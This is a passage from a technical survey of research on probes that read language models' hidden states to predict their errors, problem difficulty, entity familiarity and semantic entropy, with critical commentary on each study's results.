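Hidden states do contain some information about success in mathematics, even though the trivia probes failed on GSM8K. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself did clearly better than their trivia probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes directly on mathematics and code, searching over layers and the last few tokens of the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, the AUROC was 0.846 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.767 on GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.720 on GSM8K. Success in mathematics seems to lie along a different direction from success in trivia, but the two studies also used different prompts. The GSM8K prompt in the trivia study allowed only a final number with no working, while the models in the later study could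 write out their reasoning.

Size made little difference in this study. When the model's answer was a majority vote over five attempts, the AUROC on MATH was 0.838 for the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math and 0.845 for the 7B version. With a single attempt, it was slightly higher for the smaller model. On coding problems, the AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder at 3B and 0.90 at 7B. Training mattered more. Among four 7B versions of Qwen 2.5, the AUROC on MATH was 0.769 for the base model, 0.838 after instruction tuning, 0.846 after training on mathematics and 0.739 after training to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. Since these scores differ by up to 0.107, a comparison of sizes that doesn't hold training fixed could easily show a trend unrelated to size.

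Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that users can set to low, medium or high effort. It writes out its reasoning before answering, at greater length when effort is higher. Averaged over three sets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while a small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in place but makes it harder for a linear probe to read, though the scores for each set point to a more mundane explanation.

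| Test set | Test problems | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Small network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. Its higher average comes entirely from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC there depends on how a probe scored the two failures. The linear probe correctly ordered 21 of the 28 × 2 = 56 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.375. If those two problems had received different scores, the linear probe might have had the higher average. This is hardly any evidence that a network can recover what a linear probe misses.

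Results on the AMC, a mathematics contest for school students, are better evidence of the decline with effort. The linear probe's score on 2,975 AMC problems fell from 0.793 to 0.735 to 0.691 as effort rose, though it did not fall on MATH.

Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted one for each of five models or effort settings, then sent each problem to the option with the highest predicted chance of success minus a penalty proportional to its cost. At one penalty level, this router got 92.1% of MATH right for $12.56, including the cost of reading every model's hidden states. Using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for every problem got 92.0% right for $40.

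### Why long reasoning limits a probe

A probe on the last token of the prompt reads a hidden state computed in a single pass through the network, before the model has written anything. A reasoning model may then write thousands of tokens, trying and abandoning approaches and finding or missing its own mistakes. The hidden state may indicate what sort of problem this is and how often the model solves problems like it, but it can't record an arithmetic slip the model makes 3,000 tokens later.

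Random sampling also limits how well a probe can predict success. GPT-OSS-20B picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A probe that reads only the question can at best predict the model's success rate on that problem. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The easier half then accounts for 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. A probe that predicted every success rate exactly would score the right answer above the wrong one in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of right-wrong pairs and tie in 44%, for an AUROC of 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. No probe that reads only the question could do better. Majority voting reduces this randomness but doesn't remove it.

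Neither limit explains the GSM8K result in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study. The models wrote no working and always chose the most likely token, so the prompt alone determined the answer. The trivia direction didn't contain the relevant information.

On AMC problems, a linear probe predicted difficulty for humans, inferred from students' performance, about equally well at every effort level. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.84 at low effort and 0.83 at high effort. For predictions of the model's own success rate, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The hidden state therefore still encodes how hard a problem is for people, but this information becomes less useful for predicting where the model will fail as it solves more of the hard problems. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the researchers estimated each success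 rate from five attempts, and more problems tie at five out of five as the model improves.

### Difficulty in sixty models

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), the largest comparison of model sizes in this area, probed 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained to predict a problem's difficulty rating, which is the same for every model, rather than whether a particular model would fail the problem. The ratings for AMC problems and for Codeforces, a programming contest site, come from human performance, while those for GSM8K come from the performance of other language models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for some of the instruction-tuned models.

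| Model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

The Llama models improve at every step on all three sets. The Qwen models are flat on AMC until 72B, uneven on Codeforces, and no better on GSM8K at 72B than at 1.5B. Over all the models, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

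1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

where ρ is the rank correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For AMC they found α = 0.045, which means that a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The exponent was 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. Size accounted for 40% of the variation in the (logarithmic) gap on AMC and only 12% on GSM8K.

Larger models seem to represent human difficulty somewhat better, but the gain is small, partly because even a 1B model is good at it. This also isn't self-knowledge, since a model can represent that students find a problem hard and still solve it. Model size has the weakest effect for the GSM8K ratings, which come closer to measuring what machines find hard. However, those ratings describe other models' failures and may just be noisier.

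### Features for known and unknown names

All of these probes learn from labels that a researcher supplies. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, instead searched among directions that a sparse autoencoder had already found. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without graded answers, that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

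Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and this held across all four categories. The clearest features were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them. They asked the instruction-tuned 2B model 100 questions about unknown names and added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The model then declined to answer almost every question. The same direction could also make it decline questions about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, the researchers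 also added ten random features at the same strength.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so this result alone shows only that a very large change can produce a refusal. In a more persuasive experiment, the researchers added no vectors but edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply. They also found part of the mechanism in certain attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. These heads normally fetch facts from the name, and the "unknown" direction made them attend to it less.

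The effects on refusal were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. How much an added vector changes a model's behavior doesn't measure how well that vector separates known from unknown names, so the weaker effects aren't evidence that larger models have less self-knowledge.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, found an even stronger effect. Brzezinka built a difference-of-means direction between well-known Polish athletes and obscure or invented ones. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing it the other way cut refusals on obscure or invented ones from 73% to zero. Random vectors of the same length never caused a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense. Each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka built and tested the direction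 on the same athletes. Refusal depends on policy as well as knowledge. In a larger set, the model refused 52% to 64% of the time on real people and 3% of the time on cities.

Brzezinka also compared twelve models on how closely a familiarity probe follows the popularity of a Polish name, measured by Wikipedia page views. In Bielik, a family trained mainly for Polish, the rank correlation rose from 0.35 at 1.5B to 0.57 at 11B. In the multilingual Qwen3, it rose only from 0.08 at 1.7B to 0.11 at 14B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one 12B model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in an 8B model. Training data seems to matter more here than model size.

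A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues needed a different feature from the one for recognition to predict, before the model replied, whether its answer would be right. In an instruction-tuned 2B Gemma, that feature reached an AUROC of only 0.732. In Brzezinka's study, Qwen3-14B's hidden states separated real names from invented ones, but the model gave mostly correct answers for only seven of the 240 real people and places it was asked about.

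## Detectors that read the hidden states of a finished answer

A probe that reads only the question has to predict what the model will do. Once the model has answered, a probe can read the hidden states at the answer's tokens and estimate whether that particular answer is correct. It could therefore catch errors such as Mistral 7B's wrong digit in A. A. Milne's birth year, and give different scores to right and wrong answers to the same question.

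### The token that carries the answer

Detectors before 2024 usually read the hidden state at the last token of the question or the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read it at the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed, whatever comes after them. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and begins its reply with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they read the hidden state at "Hartford".

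To find these tokens automatically, they searched each reply for the accepted answer. If it wasn't there, they asked an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to copy the short answer from the reply. They dropped refusals and replies that yielded no valid short answer. Then they trained logistic-regression probes at several token positions, using held-out questions to choose the best layer for each position.

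The study covered ten sets of questions and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so it didn't compare different sizes within a family. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models on three of the sets. WinoBias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences that may go against gender stereotypes, and Math contains word problems. The "lowest logit" column uses the lowest raw score, before conversion to a probability, that the model gave any token of the exact answer.

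| Model and task | Lowest logit | Probe, end of question | Probe, end of reply | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

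Reading the hidden states at the exact answer instead of at the end of the question helps most on maths, where it raises the AUROC by 0.20 for Mistral and 0.23 for Llama. On trivia the gains are 0.09 and 0.06. That makes sense if getting a trivia question right depends mostly on whether the model has the fact, while a calculation can still go wrong along the way. Orgad and colleagues also traced the signal through the whole reply. It is strong just after the question, fades as the reply goes on, peaks at the exact answer and recovers somewhat towards the end.

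On trivia, their probe leads only in the instruction-tuned models, so their conclusion that it beats every other method they compared isn't quite true. In the two base models, the lowest probability of any exact answer token did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.85 against the probe's 0.84 for Mistral and 0.82 for both methods for Llama. The probe's own score is hardly higher in the instruction-tuned versions, so its lead there may come less from extra information in the hidden states than from instruction tuning making the token probabilities less informative. On WinoBias, the probe was far ahead even in the base models (0.89 against 0.58 for Mistral and 0.91 against 0.53 for Llama).

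The results also look odd on another set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In base Mistral, the average logit of the exact answer scored 0.93, better than the probe's 0.84, but the average probability of the same tokens scored 0.02, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. I wouldn't read much into either number.

All of these questions have one short answer somewhere in the reply. A biography or a summary makes many claims, and a detector would have to find and score each one. Orgad and colleagues suggest probing the most meaningful names in a longer text, but leave open-ended writing to future work.

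### A different direction for each skill

The same team then trained probes on each of the ten sets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they were little better than the AUROC of the lowest logit, which needs no training, so they are weak evidence for a general signal of truth. Probes did transfer between some sets that require similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and a set about film roles formed one such group, and three sets that test common-sense reasoning formed another.

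Even this modest result overstates how well the probes would work in practice, for two reasons. The researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know to reverse it. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on the target set. In practice, a probe that reads the answer seems to need graded answers from the kind of task it will monitor, as a pre-answer probe does.

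### Picking the right answer out of thirty

A probe can achieve a high AUROC over many questions by recognising easy questions or by distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. To test the second ability separately, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct.

One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The instruction-tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once, but the probe chose "Blaenavon". Across the trivia questions where this model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice among the samples.

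The gains are larger in that group than over all questions, because the group is defined so that taking the most common answer always scores zero.

| Model and task | Most likely tokens | Most common of 30 | Chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, TriviaQA | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B instruct, TriviaQA | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B instruct, Math | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct, TriviaQA | 69% | 71% | 73% |
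| Llama 3 8B instruct, Math | 89% | 91% | 91% |

The probe also rejects some right answers. On trivia questions that the instruction-tuned Mistral usually but not always answered correctly, a majority vote was right 99% of the time and the probe 89%. Still, the probe clearly beat a random choice on the hard questions, so the hidden states must have held some information about which answer was right, beyond how hard the question was.

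Orgad and colleagues note that Gekhman and colleagues later formally defined this phenomenon, which they call hidden knowledge. Under this definition, a model's knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer scores higher. For example, two acceptable wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs. If the model's token probabilities put the right answer first in three of them, its external knowledge is 0.5. If a probe puts it first in five, its internal knowledge is 0.83, and the difference is hidden knowledge. This measure is an AUROC within a single question, so recognizing which questions are easy doesn't raise it. External knowledge is scored from output signals such as token probabilities, not from the confidence the model would state, so hidden knowledge is not the same as the internal-stated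 gap.

Mistakes that a model consistently repeats remain the hardest to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to predict, from a single answer, how the model's 30 sampled answers would be distributed. On trivia, these probes identified questions that would draw more than ten different answers, which suggests guessing, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions that would draw the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

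### Evidence from the question and evidence from the answer

A probe on the answer token could be detecting how the answer relates to the question, or a feature of the answer that would be the same whatever the question was. Luo, Peng and colleagues argue in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) that both occur, and call them the question-anchored and answer-anchored pathways.

The researchers distinguished question-anchored cases from answer-anchored ones by blocking the flow of information from important words in the question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "capital" and "South Carolina". For a probe on a given layer, they set the attention weights from later tokens to these words to zero in that layer and all earlier ones. If this flipped the probe's prediction of whether the answer was right, they labelled the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they labelled it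 answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect.

They then ran two more tests:

- They swapped the important question tokens for those of another question, so that a right answer no longer fitted. The probe's verdict flipped much more often in question-anchored cases.
- They removed the question and passed only the answer through the model. The probe's output shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

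The labels also reflect how sure the probe is, since a small nudge flips a verdict of 51% but not one of 99%. Luo and colleagues also report a preliminary analysis in which the influence of the question's tokens on the probe fell into two clusters, one of them near zero. But they measured influence through the gradient of the probe's loss, which shrinks towards zero whenever the probe is both right and confident, so the near-zero cluster could contain confident verdicts of either kind. The answer-only test is more convincing, because if a verdict barely moves when the question is removed, most of the evidence for it must be in the answer.

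Models were less accurate in answer-anchored cases than in question-anchored ones, and the answer-anchored cases were more often about obscure people and things. This is worrying because models most need checking on obscure facts. A verdict that ignores the question can't depend on whether Columbia is the capital of the state the user asked about. It may depend on something cruder, such as how familiar the name is.

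### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Luo and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found the same two patterns in all of them. Four are base Llama models of different sizes, so we can look for a trend with size. In the table below, the first five columns of numbers give AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe on the last exact answer token. The last two columns give averages over the same four datasets for the lowest logit and for a more elaborate detector called pathway reweighting. PopQA asks about people and things of widely varying fame, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches.

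| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Average | Lowest logit | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.943 | 0.772 | 0.903 | 0.748 | 0.841 | 0.648 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.865 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.700 | 0.872 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.797 | 0.685 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.869 | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.744 | 0.818 | 0.641 | 0.851 |

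The probe's average score is highest on the smallest model. On PopQA its score drops with each increase in model size, and TriviaQA is the only dataset where it scores highest on the 70B model. Pathway reweighting strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question, depending on which pathway a case seems to use. It beats the ordinary probe at every size, but its average also falls steadily as models grow.

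I doubt that larger models really contain less information about their errors. A 1B model probably gets only the most famous PopQA subjects right, and those are easy to tell from the rest, while the subjects a larger model gets wrong are more like the ones it knows. Larger models also have longer hidden states, so their probes had more weights to fit from the same 2,000 training examples. In addition, the four models come from two releases. Even so, the table doesn't support the idea that answer-token probes improve steadily with size. The probe's average lead over the lowest logit doesn't grow steadily either. It is 0.193 at 1B, 0.121 at 3B, 0.112 at 8B and 0.178 at 70B.

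P(True) averaged 0.515 for the smallest model (1B) and 0.516 for the largest (70B), both close to chance. Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(True) ranked answers better in larger models, but the prompt in this test contained no worked examples.

Only one result appeared to improve with size. Probes predicted which pathway a case used with an average AUROC of 0.819 in Llama 3 8B and 0.870 in Llama 3 70B, and they did better with the larger model on all four sets. But they reached 0.876 in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, so performance at this level evidently doesn't require 70 billion.

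### When the probe outscores the model on multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct comparison between a probe and the model, because both can choose from the same options. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, read the hidden state just before the model names its option. The model hasn't finished its answer at that point, but the correct option is already in the prompt. They trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The knowledge-prediction gap is the disagreement between the first probe and the model.

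The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it didn't compare different model sizes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen answered 58.8% of the questions correctly and the probe got 80.1%. For Llama, the figures were 56.7% and 76.3%. On questions designed to expose age stereotypes, the probe beat Qwen by 9.3 points and Llama by 29.3. Its lead was 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning tasks and close to zero on most sets that test plain knowledge.

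Park and colleagues take this as evidence that models often fail to use what they know. They suggest that a preference for definite answers overrides that knowledge, since "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the stereotype questions but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time.

The probe's lead may instead come from learning patterns in the test. It trained on graded questions from the same benchmark, so it could have learned that "undetermined" is often right, or that TruthfulQA's correct options tend to be the more cautious ones. The model had no such training. That would explain why the probe's lead is large where correct options share a recognisable feature and nearly disappears on science exams, where they don't. This doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, but I think the name "knowledge probe" somewhat overstates what the results show.

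The team also tried to close the gap by changing the hidden state. Leaving out the constant terms, let K and P be the weights of the probes for the correct option and for the model's choice. The smallest change to h that makes the second probe's scores match the first's is

h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

Multiplying both sides by Pᵀ gives Pᵀh′ = Kᵀh, as required. In practice, the researchers aimed for 10 or 30 times the first probe's scores to make the edit stronger. Changing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. The edited directions clearly affect what the model chooses. But the correction comes from a probe fitted to the benchmark's answers, so the edit could just as easily be adding what the probe learned as drawing on knowledge the model already had. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA in its own words instead of choosing from options,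 the same edit raised its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

Park and colleagues did compare two sizes within one family on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 points | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points | 76.0% |

The gap is narrower in the larger model, whereas one would expect it to be wider if internal information improved faster than behaviour. Proportionally, though, the two improved at about the same rate. The model's error rate fell by 35%, from 43.5% to 28.4%, and the probe's fell by 33%, from 21.3% to 14.2%. The difference in the gap between the two sizes is also no larger than the differences between developers. Among the three other models tested, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 19.6 to 28.8 points.

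### Three sizes trained on known data

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared model sizes with better controls. They used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They could therefore write multiple-choice questions about facts they knew were in the training text and compare them with questions about events after the models' release.

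They report that hidden states separate rare facts well (84%) while the models express them poorly (54%), and that this difference narrows as models get larger. Subtracting a model's accuracy from a probe's separation score is somewhat imprecise, because the two measure different things. The table gives results by model size for facts in the training text, with no worked examples in the prompt. "Self-check" is how often the model correctly judged whether its own answer was right.

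| Model and source of facts | Accuracy | Self-check | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, academic papers | 75.5% | 28.0% | 80.2% |
| 13B, academic papers | 79.8% | 62.5% | 76.2% |
| 32B, academic papers | 83.0% | 83.8% | 71.3% |
| 7B, web pages | 70.1% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| 13B, web pages | 74.3% | 55.7% | 82.5% |
| 32B, web pages | 80.2% | 79.7% | 78.3% |

The model's own judgement scores higher than the probe as size increases, but this may be because the 7B model rejects most of its answers and the 32B model accepts most of its own, with neither much good at telling which are right. In the first row, a model that called all its answers wrong would score 24.5% on the self-check, and the actual score is 28.0%. In the third row, a model that called all its answers right would score 83.0%, and the actual score is 83.8%. The web results are similarly close to what rejecting or accepting every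 answer would give. An AUROC would show how well each model separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The probe's decline is also uncertain, because in this one family, whether the internal signal grows or shrinks with size depends on the prompt and the detector. With five worked examples in the prompt, the probe's score on web facts rose with size, from 81.5% to 83.6% to 85.3%, and its score on academic facts rose and then fell. SAPLMA, another internal detector, improved from 75.7% at 7B to 82.6% at 32B on the same academic questions where the linear probe got worse.

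## Semantic entropy and the probes trained to predict it

Most of the probes described so far are trained on answers graded as right or wrong. Semantic entropy needs no grading, because it measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when the model is asked the same question several times. A model that has learned the capital of France should answer Paris every time, perhaps in different words, while a model that is guessing may name several cities. Semantic entropy is calculated only from sampled output, so it is neither an internal signal nor stated confidence. But a probe can learn to predict it from hidden states, and the probe's reading is an internal signal that takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

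### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in the journal *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unsharpened.
2. Merge answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one cluster if each entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement, and it should put "Paris" and "It's Paris" together.
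3. Compute the entropy of the clusters.

The simplest version of the third step uses only counts:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the number of answers in cluster k divided by the number of samples. Suppose six of ten answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third. The values of pₖ are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each had a different one. A version that weights the answers by their token probabilities performed about the same.

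The formula for semantic entropy in the main paper on probes, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), contains what must be a misprint. It divides the counts by K, the paper's symbol for the number of clusters, but the same sentence describes the quantity as the fraction of answers in the cluster. In the example, dividing by K would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33 and an entropy of −1.02, which is impossible. *ShED-HD* (2025), which presents a small detector for edge devices, repeats the formula.

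The merging step can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when BSkyB's digital service was launched, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers went into two clusters, and the model looked uncertain about something it knew.

### Thirty pairs of model and task

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. An answer is arbitrary if a different random seed could produce a different one. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next.

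The researchers tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of 400 test questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school maths. For each question, they graded one answer sampled at low temperature and checked how well the entropy of ten other answers predicted whether it was wrong.

Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the merging step reached 0.691, so counting paraphrases as one answer raised the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True), with sampled answers and graded examples in the prompt, reached 0.698.

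A logistic-regression probe on the final hidden state did slightly worse, at 0.687. This is a weak test of probes because each training set had only 400 graded answers, while the hidden states of the Llama 2 models have at least 4,096 entries. It still shows that semantic entropy beats a probe when graded answers are scarce.

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, so disagreement among a 70B model's answers predicted errors about as well as disagreement among a 7B model's. P(True) seemed to improve with size, as Kadavath and colleagues had also found, but semantic entropy performed better at every size.

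Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ only because they cover different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored the claim by the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This score ranked true and false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, though 150 claims is a small test.

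### Paying for fewer samples

Sampling ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute per question, before counting the entailment checks. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reached the same AUROC with 59% of the samples. Their method starts with a prior over how answers are distributed across meanings, updates it with each sample, and draws more samples for questions where the entropy is still uncertain.

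The estimate also uses the probabilities of the sampled texts, which plain counting ignores. If the model gives the exact text "It's Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings can only add to it. With five possible meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.46 nats, compared with 1.61 if nothing were known. The estimate is therefore useful even after a single sample, when counting always gives zero.

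Sampling takes the most compute with reasoning models, because every sample repeats the reasoning. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy from ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.741, about the same as stated confidence. Their own score reached 0.790 from a single response. To compute it, they divide the number of hedging phrases in the reasoning, such as "perhaps", by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check", and combine the result with stated confidence.

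The two methods performed equally well on a second measure, which tracks accuracy as a system refuses more of the doubtful questions, so semantic entropy did not clearly lose. But it takes ten times as much computation, which is hard to justify for equal performance.

### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues developed semantic-entropy probes, which need no sampling once trained. For each question, they recorded a hidden state while the model processed the question or its most likely answer. They also sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training requires no correctness labels, so any suitable set of questions will do, even ones nobody can answer.

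The threshold between high and low entropy is the one that minimizes the total squared distance between each score and the average score on its side. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.8 nats, it falls between 0.3 and 1.6. Because the threshold depends on the scores, an entropy that counts as high for one model may count as low for another.

The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer. They used Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) for short answers, and two 70B Llama models for sentence-length ones. At the end of short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. At the end of the question, they did only slightly worse, so the hidden state there already contains much of the information about whether the model's answers will vary.

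Some of that information is about the question rather than the model. The biomedical set contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few distinct meanings. The probe for Llama 2 7B scored very highly on this set even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues think it was probably just detecting the yes-or-no questions.

They therefore changed what the model knew without changing the questions, by putting a passage containing the answer before each trivia question. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was not trained on any questions with passages, yet its predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

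This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the type of question. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control, because the probe might respond to any long text before the question. The starting accuracy is puzzling, because the same paper reports 64.8% accuracy for this model on short trivia answers. The two experiments evidently differed in some way besides the passage.

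### An advantage that doesn't change with size

A probe that predicts semantic entropy is useful only if entropy predicts errors. On the kinds of question used in training, semantic-entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, although their training data didn't mark which answers were right. The average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic-entropy probes (one point is 0.01).

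The semantic-entropy probes did better than the correctness probes on new tasks. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on the others. The table gives the average difference in their scores, with its standard error.

| Model | Length of answers | Lead in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
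| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

For short answers, the lead is nearly the same in Llama 2 7B and 70B. This is weak evidence that size makes no difference, because the standard errors could hide a real difference of about six points in either direction. Answer length seems to matter more than size, at least in Llama 2 70B, where the lead shrinks from 7.9 points for short answers to 2.2 for longer ones.

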